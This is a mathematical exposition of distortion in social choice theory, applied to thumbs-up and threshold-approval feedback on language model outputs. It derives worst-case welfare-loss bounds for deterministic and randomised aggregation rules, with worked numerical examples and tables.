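# Threshold approvals of AI outputs: how much welfare is lost, and how much randomised aggregation recovers

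## Private utilities, approval ratings and the measure of lost welfare

Threshold approval asks people only whether an option is good enough for them. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer works this way, as does a pass-or-fail grade, and a star rating adds a few levels. Someone who loves an answer and someone who finds it barely good enough press the same button. How much each of them values the answer stays private, so a decision based on button presses can select an option that does the group far less good than another available option. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining people's preferences into one decision, measures this loss by a worst-case ratio called *distortion*.

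Companies that build language models collect human judgments of outputs to steer a model after its first training on text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists demonstrations, numerical ratings, critiques, free comments and comparisons as the forms these judgments take. Standard methods treat disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. The survey argues that when raters really do want different things, fitting one score to all of them already aggregates their preferences, and settles conflicts between them without making the method visible. Model outputs then raise an old problem about elections, which is how well a decision can serve people whose reports leave out most of what they care about.

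### What raters value and what they report

Take a single prompt, $m$ candidate outputs and $n$ raters who judge them. (Papers on voting speak of voters and of candidates or alternatives.) Rater $i$ attaches to each output $x$ a number $u_i(x) \ge 0$, the rater's *utility* for that output. Nobody collects these numbers. The raters may not even know them, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, point out, because putting exact values on options is hard mental work. The *social welfare* of an output is the sum of all the raters' utilities for it:

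$$\mathrm{SW}(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x).$$

Adding up utilities in this way assumes that people have numerical utilities, that one person's utility is comparable with another's, and that the sum is the right thing to maximise. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) list these assumptions in *Optimal social choice functions*. They concede that none of them holds in every collective decision, but defend them as roughly right for recommender systems, web search and product design. Anyone who thinks the worst-off rater should count for more will want a different measure.

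Most of the theory also assumes *unit-sum normalisation*, which means that each rater's utilities over the $m$ outputs add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as giving everyone an equal pool of "utility points" to distribute. Without it, a rater whose numbers run twice as high has twice the influence on which output counts as best. With it, the $n$ raters distribute $n$ points in total, so the average output has welfare $n/m$ and the best output has at least that much, a bound that will come up repeatedly. However, the assumption hides the difference between a rater who is delighted with every output and one who finds them all useless, because both end up with a utility of $1/m$ for each output.

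A *threshold approval* is a report that an output's utility is at least some threshold $\tau$. The threshold is *common* if the designer sets it and applies the same one to every rater. With $t$ thresholds instead of one, a rater sorts the outputs into $t+1$ levels, so thresholds at 0.5 and 0.1 give three. The report does not rank outputs within a level, so a rater who puts two outputs in the middle level might value one at 0.11 and the other at 0.49. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) uses this model to study the choice of a committee of any size. Choosing one output is the special case of a committee with one member. The model assumes that the designer fixes the thresholds before anyone reports, which is a real restriction because a thumbs-up button does not specify a threshold.

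A *rule* turns the reports into a choice. A *deterministic rule* maps them to one output, such as the one with the most approvals. A *randomised rule* maps them to a probability distribution over outputs, and its score is its expected welfare, averaged over the rule's random draws. Drawing an output uniformly at random, regardless of the reports, is also a randomised rule, and under unit-sum normalisation its expected welfare is always $n/m$.

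### Ten raters and four outputs

Suppose ten raters judge outputs A, B, C and D with a common approval threshold of 0.25. Six find the outputs nearly equal, with A slightly better. The other four get some value from B and almost none from the others, perhaps because only B avoids jargon.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each of the six raters | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Utility of each of the four raters | 0 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
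| Approvals | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social welfare | 1.68 | 5.20 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The six approve only A, since 0.24 is just below the threshold, and the four approve only B. A wins by 6 approvals to 4. Its welfare is 6 × 0.28 + 4 × 0 = 1.68, while B's is 6 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.94 = 5.20, about 3.1 times as much.

Throwing the ratings away would have done better. A uniformly random pick yields 10/4 = 2.50 on average, well above 1.68.

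A rule that picks B would not necessarily be better, as the following second set of utilities for the same ten people illustrates.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each of the six raters | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Utility of each of the four raters | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Approvals | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Social welfare | 6.78 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Again the six raters approve only A and the four approve only B. This time A is the best output by a wide margin, and a rule that chose B would lose a factor of about 5.7 in welfare. The reports are identical in the two tables, so any rule that uses only the reports must behave identically in both. Full rankings may not help either. If the raters break ties suitably, the six rank the outputs A, B, C, D and the four rank them B, C, D, A under both sets of utilities. The designer doesn't know the strength of each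 side's preference, and distortion measures the welfare lost as a result.

### The definition of distortion

Write $S$ for the reports, $f$ for the rule and $f(S)$ for the rule's choice, or its distribution over choices. For a single output, the definition in Latifian and colleagues' paper reads

$$\mathrm{dist}(f,\tau) \;=\; \sup_{S}\;\; \sup_{u \text{ consistent with } S}\;\; \frac{\max_{x} \mathrm{SW}(x,u)}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim f(S)}\big[\mathrm{SW}(x,u)\big]}.$$

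The numerator is the welfare of the best output. The denominator is the expected welfare of the rule's choice, which for a deterministic rule is the welfare of the chosen output. The inner supremum (the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when one exists) runs over all unit-sum utilities that would have produced the reports $S$, and the outer one runs over all possible reports, with any number of raters. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible welfare. A distortion of 3 means that the rule always achieves at least a third of the best possible welfare, and that no larger fraction is guaranteed.

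The two tables above use hand-picked numbers, whereas the inner supremum covers every table that fits the reports. With ten raters, one can do that search by hand. A rater who approves of A alone values each of the other three outputs at less than 0.25, which leaves more than 0.25 for A. The worst case for picking A is when the six raters who approve of it value A and B at close to 0.25 each, and the other four put their whole point on B. B's welfare then approaches 6 × 0.25 + 4 = 5.5 and A's approaches 1.5, a ratio of about 3.67. Exchanging the two groups gives a ratio approaching 7 for picking B. Picking C or D can lose everything, because it is possible that nobody values them. A is therefore the safest single choice on these reports.

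Random choice carries less risk here. A uniform pick always has an expected welfare of 2.5, and no output that fits the reports can exceed a welfare of 7, so its ratio never passes 2.8. A lottery that uses the reports does better. Choosing A with probability 54% and B with 46% keeps the ratio at about 1.65 or below, whatever the utilities are, because the better of the two outputs always has at least a 46% chance of being chosen.

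*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) gave the first formal definition of the welfare lost when an election uses only voters' rankings. Its motivation came from software agents, which usually hold an exact utility for every candidate when they vote on a joint decision. The loss can be large even in very simple elections. Boutilier and colleagues describe an election with $m$ alternatives in which half the voters rank $a$ first, half rank $b$ first, and the rule picks $a$. If the supporters of $b$ value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the supporters of $a$ value every alternative at $1/m$, then $b$ has $m+1$ times the welfare of $a$. Because this ratio increases with the number of alternatives, results in the field are stated as rates of growth in $m$.

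Procaccia and Rosenschein excluded such cases by tightly restricting the utilities. Boutilier and colleagues (first version 2012) instead allowed any utilities that sum to 1 and let the rule choose at random. For rankings, the best possible distortion is now known to grow like $m^2$ for deterministic rules and like $\sqrt{m}$ for randomised ones. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) supplied the last step with a rule they presented in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*.

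The definition does not require rankings. Anshelevich and colleagues describe how researchers came to use distortion for any loss that results from incomplete information about utilities. This includes the loss from threshold questions, which earlier work had put to voters in participatory budgeting (residents deciding how to spend a public budget). Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied the measure to the training of language models. Their ratio compares the best average utility that any permitted model could give its users with the average utility that the trained model gives them. The ratio has the same structure, but their numbers do not transfer directly to thumbs-up data, because they work with noisy comparisons between pairs of outputs instead of approvals, and their utilities lie between 0 and 1 without having to sum to 1.

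### Worst cases and typical cases

A bound on distortion holds for every population of raters and requires no data about their utilities, which is why it appeals to a designer who sees only approvals. However, it does not measure how often the worst case occurs. Even with a distortion of 3.67 on the reports above, the approval winner could be the best output nearly every time such reports arrive.

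Distortion can also rank two rules in the opposite order from the one a practitioner would choose. On the ten raters' reports, the uniform pick has the better worst case, 2.8 against 3.67 for the approval winner. But if the second table is the true one, the approval winner is optimal and the uniform pick loses a factor of 2.7. Which rule is preferable in practice depends on how often each kind of table occurs, which distortion by design does not measure.

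Boutilier and colleagues ran experiments in which typical losses were far below the worst case. They generated 1,000 random electorates for each of several sizes, drew every utility uniformly from an interval, and applied the Borda count, which gives an alternative $m-1$ points for a first place, $m-2$ for a second and so on down to 0. The average ratio stayed below 1.01, and no electorate's ratio exceeded 1.1. They also used real ratings of eight jokes by some 50,000 people, whom they divided into groups of 100. The rule closest to approval, which gives a point to each person's three favourite jokes, had an average ratio of 1.0113 and a ratio of about 1.15 in the worst group. These losses are small, but the conditions were favourable. Random groups from one large pool of joke readers will seldom contain a minority with a great deal at stake and a majority that hardly cares, the combination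 that caused the large losses in the first table. Boutilier and colleagues call the results limited and "merely suggestive".

The welfare loss can be large even on average. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) define *average distortion* as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the rule's choice, when all utilities are drawn independently from one distribution. If that distribution is uniform over an interval of non-negative values, even choosing an alternative at random loses at most a factor of 2. But they also construct a distribution under which every rule based on rankings, randomised or not, has an average distortion of order $m$. Each utility is 1 with probability $1/(nm)$ and 0 otherwise, so on average only one of the $nm$ utilities is 1. Voters who value every alternative at 0 must still rank them, and their arbitrary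 rankings make it hard to identify the alternative that someone does value.

That example shows a problem with rankings and unnormalised utilities more than with approvals. When every utility is 0 or 1, an approval at any threshold between the two reveals the utility exactly, so counting approvals always finds the best output. The typical loss depends on the combination of report type and population, so a small average loss for one combination is weak evidence about another. A worst-case bound at least separates what follows from the reports alone from what a designer assumes about the people who gave them.

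How large can the loss from threshold approvals of AI outputs become as the number of outputs, $m$, grows, and how much of it does choosing at random recover? For one well-placed common threshold, Latifian and colleagues bound the distortion by $4m$ for a deterministic rule and by $2\sqrt{m}$ for a randomised one.

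## The loss from one approval threshold under a deterministic rule

A simple procedure achieves the bound of $4m$. Latifian and colleagues set the threshold at $\tau = 1/(2m)$, collect the approvals, and replace each rater's unknown utility for an output with a *virtual utility*, the lowest value consistent with the rater's report on that output. This value is $\tau$ if the rater approves the output, because it must then be worth at least $\tau$ to that rater, and 0 otherwise, because it may be worth nothing. The rule picks the output with the highest total virtual utility.

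With one threshold, the output with the most approvals has the highest total virtual utility. If $a(x)$ raters approve output $x$, its virtual utilities add up to $\tau \cdot a(x)$, and $\tau$ is the same for every output. Virtual utilities give different results from a plain count only when there are more levels.

In the earlier example with ten raters and four outputs, A won in both tables at a threshold of 0.25, although B was far better in the first. With Latifian and colleagues' threshold, which is 0.125 for $m = 4$, the rule picks the best output in both tables. In the first table, the six raters now approve every output, since they value each at 0.24 or more, and the other four raters still approve only B. B therefore gets ten approvals and the other outputs get six each. In the second table, the six raters approve only A and the other four approve every output, so A gets ten approvals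 and the other outputs get four each. Other utilities can still produce a large loss at this threshold.

### The upper bound

Let $w$ be the output with the most approvals and $x^*$ the output with the highest welfare. The proof that $w$ has at least $1/(4m)$ of the welfare of $x^*$ takes three steps.

1. Raters who do not approve $x^*$ value it at less than $1/(2m)$ each. There are at most $n$ of them, so their utilities for $x^*$ add up to at most $n/(2m)$. Under unit-sum normalisation the best output has welfare of at least $n/m$. The unapproved part is therefore at most half of the optimal welfare, and the other half or more comes from raters who approve $x^*$.
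2. Raters who approve $x^*$ value it at 1 at most, and the rule credits each of them with $1/(2m)$. It underestimates their utilities by a factor of at most $2m$.
3. The winner $w$ has at least as many approvals as $x^*$, and its true welfare is at least its virtual welfare.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{SW}(w) \;\ge\; \frac{a(w)}{2m} \;\ge\; \frac{a(x^*)}{2m} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2m}\Big(\mathrm{SW}(x^*) - \frac{n}{2m}\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{SW}(x^*)}{4m}.$$

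The same steps with any threshold $\tau$ below $1/m$ give a bound of $1/(\tau(1-m\tau))$. Raising the threshold allows more utility to go unapproved, but lowering it reduces the utility that each approval guarantees. The bound is smallest at $\tau = 1/(2m)$, where it equals $4m$.

A different way of counting gives a better constant. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) studies cooperating software agents that cannot send each other much data, such as Mars rovers agreeing on a joint plan. Each agent approves every alternative worth at least $1/m$ to it, which is its average utility per alternative because its utilities sum to 1.

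Nobody's utilities can all lie below their average, so each rater approves at least one output. The $n$ raters thus cast at least $n$ approvals on $m$ outputs, and the winner receives at least $n/m$ of them. The best output is worth at most 1 to each rater who approves it and less than $1/m$ to each of the others, so

$$\mathrm{SW}(x^*) \;\le\; a(x^*) + \frac{n - a(x^*)}{m} \;\le\; \Big(2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\,a(w).$$

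The winner's welfare is at least $a(w)/m$. Dividing the upper bound on the optimal welfare by this lower bound shows that the distortion is at most $2m-1$, about half of $4m$. The $4m$ bound is looser because Latifian and colleagues use a single proof for committees of every size and any number of thresholds.

### The lower bounds

A threshold that is too strict removes the guarantee. Suppose the threshold exceeds $1/(m-1)$ and no rater approves anything. The rule must still choose an output, and because it is deterministic, it always chooses the same one on these reports. Every rater might value that output at 0 and each of the other $m-1$ outputs at $1/(m-1)$. These values are all below the threshold, so they are consistent with the reports. In that case, the rule has chosen the only worthless output. Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues gave this argument for residents voting on public projects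 in *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, and Latifian and colleagues extend it to committees.

The raters in this construction may be very happy with every output but one. Normalisation hides this, and under a strict threshold they then approve no outputs.

Now suppose that the threshold is at most $1/(m-1)$, and that every rater approves the same two outputs, A and B, and nothing else. Choosing a third output risks losing everything, since the raters may all value it at 0. The rule therefore has to choose A or B. Say it chooses A. The reports allow every rater to value A at exactly $\tau$ and B at $1-\tau$, in which case the rule loses a factor of

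$$\frac{1-\tau}{\tau} \;=\; \frac{1}{\tau} - 1 \;\ge\; m-2.$$

If the rule had chosen B, swapping the two values would give the same loss. Latifian and colleagues state the result in terms of the gap between consecutive thresholds, within which utilities can vary without changing the report. With a single threshold, the relevant gap is from $\tau$ to 1.

Both arguments apply to every deterministic rule because they require only that identical reports lead to the same choice. Together with the upper bound, they show that the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule with one common threshold grows in proportion to $m$.

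Caragiannis and Procaccia showed that, for rules that count approvals, the loss can reach at least $(m-1)/2$ whatever fixed method raters use to turn their utilities into approvals. This bound still applies if people are asked for approvals in another way, for example by approving their three favourites, or everything within 10% of their favourite.

Their proof needs only two types of rater. Type 1 values output $a$ at 0 and all the others equally, at $1/(m-1)$. Type 2 values $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0. Any sensible recipe makes type 2 approve only $a$, and makes type 1 approve at least one other output, $b$, but not $a$. Otherwise a population of a single type could elect a worthless output. If half the raters belong to each type, $a$ and $b$ tie, and $a$ has $m-1$ times the welfare of $b$. (The factor of one half in the theorem covers odd numbers of raters, and the theorem assumes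 that ties go the wrong way.)

### One hundred outputs

With $m = 100$, the limit $1/(m-1)$ is about 0.0101, so the threshold must be roughly 0.01 or lower. Latifian and colleagues' results then put the best achievable guarantee between $m - 2 = 98$ and $4m = 400$, and Caragiannis and Procaccia's bound lowers the upper end to 199.

| Threshold | Worst-case loss of any deterministic rule | Worst-case loss of the most-approved output |
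|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.01 | at least 199 | 199 |
| 0.005 | at least 199 | at most 299 |
| 0.001 | at least 999 | at most 1,099 |

The last column comes from Caragiannis and Procaccia's way of counting, which gives a bound of $1/\tau - 1 + m$ for any threshold $\tau$ up to $1/m$. A very lenient threshold is therefore also a poor choice, because nearly everything passes it.

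The figure of 199 in the second row is exact. Suppose 100 raters each approve a single output, a different one each time, and the rule chooses the first output. Its only supporter may value it just above 0.01 and every other output just below 0.01, while the other 99 raters value it at 0. Its welfare is then about 0.01. The second output's only supporter may value it at 1 and everyone else at just under 0.01, so its welfare is about 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, or 199 times as much. No deterministic rule can avoid this, since every output has exactly one approval and whichever one the rule chooses could be the one with welfare of about 0.01.

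With 100 outputs, a threshold of 0.01 is each rater's average value for an output, so it is not as low as it may look. To make such a threshold usable, Benadè and colleagues suggest asking voters to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the options and to select every option that would receive at least a given number. For a threshold of 0.01, that number is 10.

These guarantees compare badly with that of a uniformly random pick. No output can have a welfare above $n$, so the pick's expected welfare of $n/m$ is within a factor of $m$ of the optimum, which is 100 here. Collecting 100 judgments from every rater and choosing the output with the most approvals guarantees only a factor of 199, and no deterministic rule with one threshold can guarantee less than 98. The worst-case loss from such rules therefore grows at least as fast with $m$ as the loss from a random pick, which uses no feedback.

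The comparison favours the random pick in one respect, because the pick's guarantee is an average over draws. If all raters put their whole point on the same output, a random pick misses it 99 times out of 100, whereas the approval count selects it every time. Also, a deterministic rule without feedback has unbounded loss, because the output it always chooses may be worthless to everyone. Approvals reduce that loss to 199.

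The random pick does badly when the raters agree on one excellent output, but in the 199-fold example, where support is scattered, its expected welfare is 1 and the best possible is 1.99. Because the two methods fail on different reports, a rule that mixes them can do much better than either.

### Ordinary cases

To see what a large loss requires, split the welfare of an output into two parts. Let $p(x)$ be the average utility of $x$ among the raters who approve it, and $q(x)$ its average among those who do not. Then

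$$\mathrm{SW}(x) = a(x)\,p(x) + \big(n-a(x)\big)\,q(x).$$

If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every output, the output with the most approvals also has the highest welfare. Choosing by approval count loses a lot of welfare only when the strength of approval differs greatly between outputs. In the example with two outputs and a threshold of 0.01, everyone who approves A must find it barely acceptable, and the same people must value B 99 times as much. People will like some real outputs more strongly than others, but a factor of 99 between two outputs that everyone approves would require an unusual population.

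Pivato (2013) formalised this kind of reasoning in *Statistical utilitarianism*, showing that in a sufficiently large population with certain statistical regularities, approval voting often identifies an alternative with the highest or nearly the highest total utility, because errors that are independent from person to person average out. The population can need to be very large. In a worked example for a simpler procedure, which averages noisy reports of the utilities themselves, 600,000 voters are enough to come within about 1% of the utility range of the optimum with 99% probability. Feedback on language models often involves far fewer people, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as a sparse set of judgments from a small subset of evaluators. Pivato's result is therefore at best suggestive for a single prompt with a handful of raters.

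A designer can also compute the worst case for the reports actually received, as in the earlier example with ten raters. Suppose that 1,000 raters judge 100 outputs at a threshold of 0.01, and that 900 approve only A, 90 only B and 10 only C. A's welfare is at least 900 × 0.01 = 9. B's is at most 90 + 910 × 0.01 = 99.1, and C's is lower still. Because A has a clear lead in approvals, choosing it loses at most a factor of about 11, far below the general bound of 199. A random pick on the same reports can lose a factor of about 90, because its expected welfare is 10 and A's may be as high as 901.

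Benadè and colleagues turned this calculation into a general method that uses linear programming to find the choice with the smallest worst-case loss for any given set of reports. On data from a 2016 Boston budgeting vote with ten projects, the deterministic version for threshold approvals took less than five minutes for a sample of 500 voters. In their experiments, deterministic choices of this kind lost a few per cent of welfare on average.

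Such a calculation can also favour an output with fewer approvals. Take 100 outputs again, with a threshold of 0.005, and suppose that 40 raters approve only A, while 41 others approve everything except A. Every other output then beats A by 41 approvals to 40. But a rater who approves only A values each of the other 99 outputs at less than 0.005, which leaves more than 0.505 for A. These 40 raters therefore give A a welfare of more than 20.2. The other 41 may value the approval winner at only 0.005 each, for a total of about 0.2. Choosing A loses at most about 5% of the best possible welfare, but the best possible welfare can be nearly 200 times that of the approval winner. Virtual utilities do not reflect this difference because they are calculated from each approval separately, regardless of how many other outputs the same rater approved.

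With AI outputs, the designer chooses $m$, because a language model can generate any number of responses, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates. Collecting ratings on 4 responses instead of 100 reduces Caragiannis and Procaccia's bound from 199 to 7. However, distortion compares the chosen response only with the others on the list, so this reduction doesn't account for any loss from not generating a better one.

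Halpern and colleagues point out that sampled responses tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, and that the size of each cluster depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want. Suppose that 100 responses consist of five answers, each in 20 interchangeable wordings. A rater who values all wordings of an answer equally can value none of them above 1/20, and the proofs then apply as if there were only five outputs. The most-approved response at a threshold of 0.01 loses at most a factor of 9, and a random pick loses at most a factor of 5. If the clusters differ in size, these bounds can improve much less, because a rater may still give their whole point to an answer that has only one wording.

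## What choosing at random recovers

Choosing the output with the most approvals and choosing one uniformly at random fail on different reports, so Latifian and colleagues combine the two. With probability 1/2, their rule chooses the output with the most approvals. Otherwise, it chooses one of the $m$ outputs uniformly at random.

The randomised rule also uses a higher common threshold, $1/\sqrt{m}$ instead of $1/(2m)$. With 100 outputs, the threshold rises from 0.005 to 0.1, so an approval guarantees twenty times as much utility. Each rater's utilities add up to 1, so nobody can approve more than ten outputs. A threshold this strict would leave a deterministic rule without any guarantee, but the coin toss prevents this. If nobody approves anything, every output is worth less than 0.1 to every rater, so even the best one is not very good and a random pick loses only a limited amount.

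### The guarantee

The steps of the deterministic proof also bound the approval branch at this higher threshold. The approval winner $w$ has a welfare of at least $\tau\,(\mathrm{SW}(x^*) - n\tau)$, where $x^*$ is again the best output and $n\tau$ allows for the raters who do not approve it. The random branch has an expected welfare of $n/m$. Half of each gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}] \;\ge\; \frac{\tau}{2}\big(\mathrm{SW}(x^*) - n\tau\big) + \frac{n}{2m} \;=\; \frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{SW}(x^*) + \frac{n}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{m} - \tau^2\Big).$$

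At $\tau = 1/\sqrt{m}$ the last bracket is zero, which leaves $\mathrm{SW}(x^*)/(2\sqrt{m})$. The distortion is therefore at most $2\sqrt{m}$, or 20 for 100 outputs.

The following table shows how the two branches share the work when 1,000 raters judge 100 outputs at a threshold of 0.1.

| Welfare of the best output | Guaranteed welfare of the approval winner | Expected welfare of a random pick | Average of the two | Loss at most |
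|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 500 | 40 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

When the best output's welfare is at most $n/\sqrt{m}$, which is 100 here, the approvals may be useless and the random branch provides the whole guarantee. Above 100, some raters must approve the best output, and the approval branch adds enough to keep the loss at 20. The last row is pessimistic, because an output can have a welfare of 1,000 only if every rater puts their whole point on it. That output then also wins the approval count, and the rule loses just under a factor of 2.

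The loss can, however, come arbitrarily close to 20. Suppose one rater approves only $w$, at a utility of 0.1, and the other 999 approve nothing, valuing $w$ at 0 and $x^*$ at just under 0.1. The welfare of $x^*$ is then about 100. The approval branch yields 0.1 and the random branch 10, so the average is 5.05 and the loss is about 19.8. As more raters like the 999 are added, the loss tends to 20.

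The $2\sqrt{m}$ guarantee is better than that of a uniformly random pick, which never loses more than a factor of $m$, only when there are more than four outputs. With exactly four, both bounds are 4. In the earlier example with ten raters and four outputs, the new threshold is 0.5, and the output with the most approvals is the best one in both tables. The random branch therefore only lowers welfare, and the rule loses factors of about 1.35 and 1.46.

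### The same rule in 2023

*The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff* (Ebadian, Latifian and Shah, 2023) had already given a bound of order $\sqrt{m}$ for one threshold, using the same coin toss and the same threshold of $1/\sqrt{m}$. Its bound for a general threshold $\tau$ is $2(1/\tau + m\tau)$, which equals $4\sqrt{m}$ at $\tau = 1/\sqrt{m}$. The 2026 paper by Latifian and colleagues halves the constant and extends the result to committees and to several thresholds.

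The difference in the constant comes from one step. Ebadian, Latifian and Shah split the best output's welfare into a part from raters who approve it and a part from raters who do not. They compare the approved part with the approval branch, which gives a ratio of $1/\tau$, and the unapproved part with the random branch, which gives $m\tau$, and then add the two ratios. But the sum of the numerators divided by the sum of the denominators cannot exceed the larger of the two ratios. Using the larger ratio instead of the sum turns their argument into a second proof of the $2\sqrt{m}$ bound.

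They mainly studied elections in which approvals select two finalists and a majority vote then decides between them. The second vote adds information but makes the worst case worse. The best possible distortion rises from order $m$ to order $m^2$ if the finalists are chosen deterministically, and from order $\sqrt{m}$ to order $m$ if they are chosen at random.

An example like theirs shows why. Suppose that 499 of 1,000 raters give their whole point to output A, and the other 501 value A at 0 and the remaining 99 outputs equally. A's welfare is 499, and every other output's is about 5. But the 501 prefer every other output to A, so A loses every head-to-head vote, and a procedure that ends with such a vote loses a factor of nearly 99 in welfare. Under the half-and-half rule with a threshold of 0.1, A gets 499 approvals and no other output gets any, so the expected welfare is about 255, a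 loss of less than a factor of 2. A designer who adds a final pairwise comparison to approval data should therefore not decide it by majority vote alone.

### Why no rule beats order √m

A randomised rule can spread its choices, but its probabilities must add up to 1. If the reports treat $s$ outputs alike, the rule picks at least one of them with probability at most $1/s$, and that output could be the valuable one. Latifian and colleagues use this idea to derive a lower bound of $\sqrt{m-1}/4$, which holds for every randomised rule and every common threshold the designer might choose.

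Their argument uses one set of reports against strict thresholds and another against lenient ones.

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ exceeds $1/m$ and nobody approves anything. At least one output then has a probability of at most $1/m$ of being picked. Every rater may value that output at just under $\tau$ and divide the rest of their one point equally among the others. With 100 outputs and a threshold of 0.1, that output is worth almost 0.1 to each rater, and the other 99 are worth about 0.009 each. The rule's expected welfare is at most $n/m$, or 0.01 per rater, so it loses a factor of almost $m\tau$, which is 10.

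**A lenient threshold.** Suppose that every rater approves the same $s$ outputs and no others. The rule picks one of these with probability at most $1/s$. Every rater may value that output at $1-(s-1)\tau$, the other approved outputs at exactly $\tau$, and the rest at 0. The approved outputs then share the whole point, so the rule's expected welfare is at most $n/s$. It loses a factor of at least

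$$s\,\big(1-(s-1)\tau\big).$$

Now let $s = \sqrt{m}$, and assume this is a whole number. With 100 outputs, the strict-threshold loss is $100\tau$ and the lenient-threshold loss is $10(1-9\tau)$. Raising the threshold increases the first and reduces the second. They are equal at $\tau = 1/19$, where both are about 5.3, so no common threshold keeps both losses below about 5.3. For general $m$, the same calculation gives $m/(2\sqrt{m}-1)$, which is slightly more than $\sqrt{m}/2$.

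The lower bound of 5.3 is about twice the 2.5 that Latifian and colleagues' published bound gives for 100 outputs. Theirs is smaller because their estimates have to work for committees of any size. Both lower bounds grow like $\sqrt{m}$, as the upper bound does. The upper bound of 20 is still almost four times the lower bound of 5.3, and a better rule or a better counterexample might narrow that gap.

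### A coin toss cannot repair the wrong threshold

The two constructions also limit how well a rule can do once the designer has fixed a threshold and collected the approvals. For any $\tau$ of at least $1/(m-1)$, Latifian and colleagues' lemmas imply that every randomised rule loses at least the larger of $m\tau/2$ and $1/(4\tau)$. With 100 outputs, this lower bound is 5 at a threshold of 0.1 and 25 at 0.5. The exact count for a single output, with $s$ chosen to maximise the loss, often gives a higher bound.

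| Threshold, for 100 outputs | Any randomised rule: bound from the published lemmas | Any randomised rule: exact count | Worst-case loss of the half-and-half rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 25 | at least 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | at least 5 | at least 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | at least 5 | at least 5.5 | about 32 |
| 0.01 | at least 24.75 | at least 25.5 | 99 |
| 0.005 | at least 24.75 | at least 50.5 | about 133 |

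The last row uses the threshold from Latifian and colleagues' deterministic rule. Their lemma gives a bound of 99/4, or 24.75, but Ebadian, Latifian and Shah had already proved a stronger bound of $m/2$ for every threshold up to $1/(2m)$. In their example, every rater values 99 of the outputs at 0.005 and the remaining one at 0.505. Each rater approves all the outputs, so the approvals don't show which one is valuable. The rule picks it with probability at most 1/100 and loses a factor of 50.5.

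If a designer collects approvals at 0.005, runs the deterministic rule, and later learns that randomised rules have better guarantees, adding the coin toss at that stage still leaves a loss of order $m$. The half-and-half rule then has a worse guarantee than a random pick without any feedback. If all the raters approve A and B, value A at 0.005 and B at 0.995, and the tie in approvals is broken in favour of A, the rule's expected welfare is 0.0075 per rater. It loses a factor of about 133, while a random pick loses a factor of 99.5. At this threshold, raters may approve both an output they barely value and one they value far more, and no lottery over the outputs can recover the distinction. The designer would have to ask the raters again with a higher threshold.

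The best threshold for the worst case is not necessarily the best one on average. Ebadian, Latifian and Shah simulated elections with 200 voters and up to 100 candidates, drawing each voter's utilities uniformly from all those that sum to 1. They ran 1,000 elections per setting and compared 13 rules, including the half-and-half rule. In their comparison of thresholds, all but one of the rules had their smallest average loss at about $2/m$. For 100 candidates this is 0.02, which is much closer to the deterministic setting than to 0.1.

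A threshold of 0.1 is too strict for such voters. When utilities come from this distribution, a voter values a given candidate at $\tau$ or more with probability $(1-\tau)^{m-1}$. At $\tau = 0.02$ this is about 13.5%, so a typical voter approves 13 or 14 of the 100 candidates. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is about 0.003%, and all 200 voters together cast fewer than one approval on average, so the half-and-half rule is little more than a random pick. The threshold of $1/\sqrt{m}$ protects against populations in which a few outputs matter a great deal to some raters, but it produces nearly empty reports when everyone's utility is spread thinly over many outputs.

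### How much randomness is enough

A rule that ignores the feedback half of the time is hard to recommend to anyone who paid for the feedback. The published proof uses a fair coin, but its inequality works for any weight $p$ on the random branch:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}] \;\ge\; (1-p)\,\tau\,\big(\mathrm{SW}(x^*) - n\tau\big) + \frac{p\,n}{m}.$$

The two terms that contain $n$ cancel when $(1-p)\tau^2 = p/m$. The matching threshold and the resulting guarantee are therefore

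$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,m}}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{SW}(x^*)}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}]} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The bound is $2\sqrt{m}$ at $p = 0.5$, about $3.3\sqrt{m}$ at 0.1 and about $10\sqrt{m}$ at 0.01. It is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so a designer concerned with the worst case has no reason to choose a higher weight. In the table below, the $p = 0$ row is the deterministic rule at a threshold of $1/m$. The last column covers an easy case, in which all the raters put their whole point on the same output.

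| Weight $p$ on the random branch | Threshold for 100 outputs | Loss at most, 100 outputs | Loss at most, 10,000 outputs | Share of the best welfare kept when all agree, 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 20 | 200 | 50.5% |
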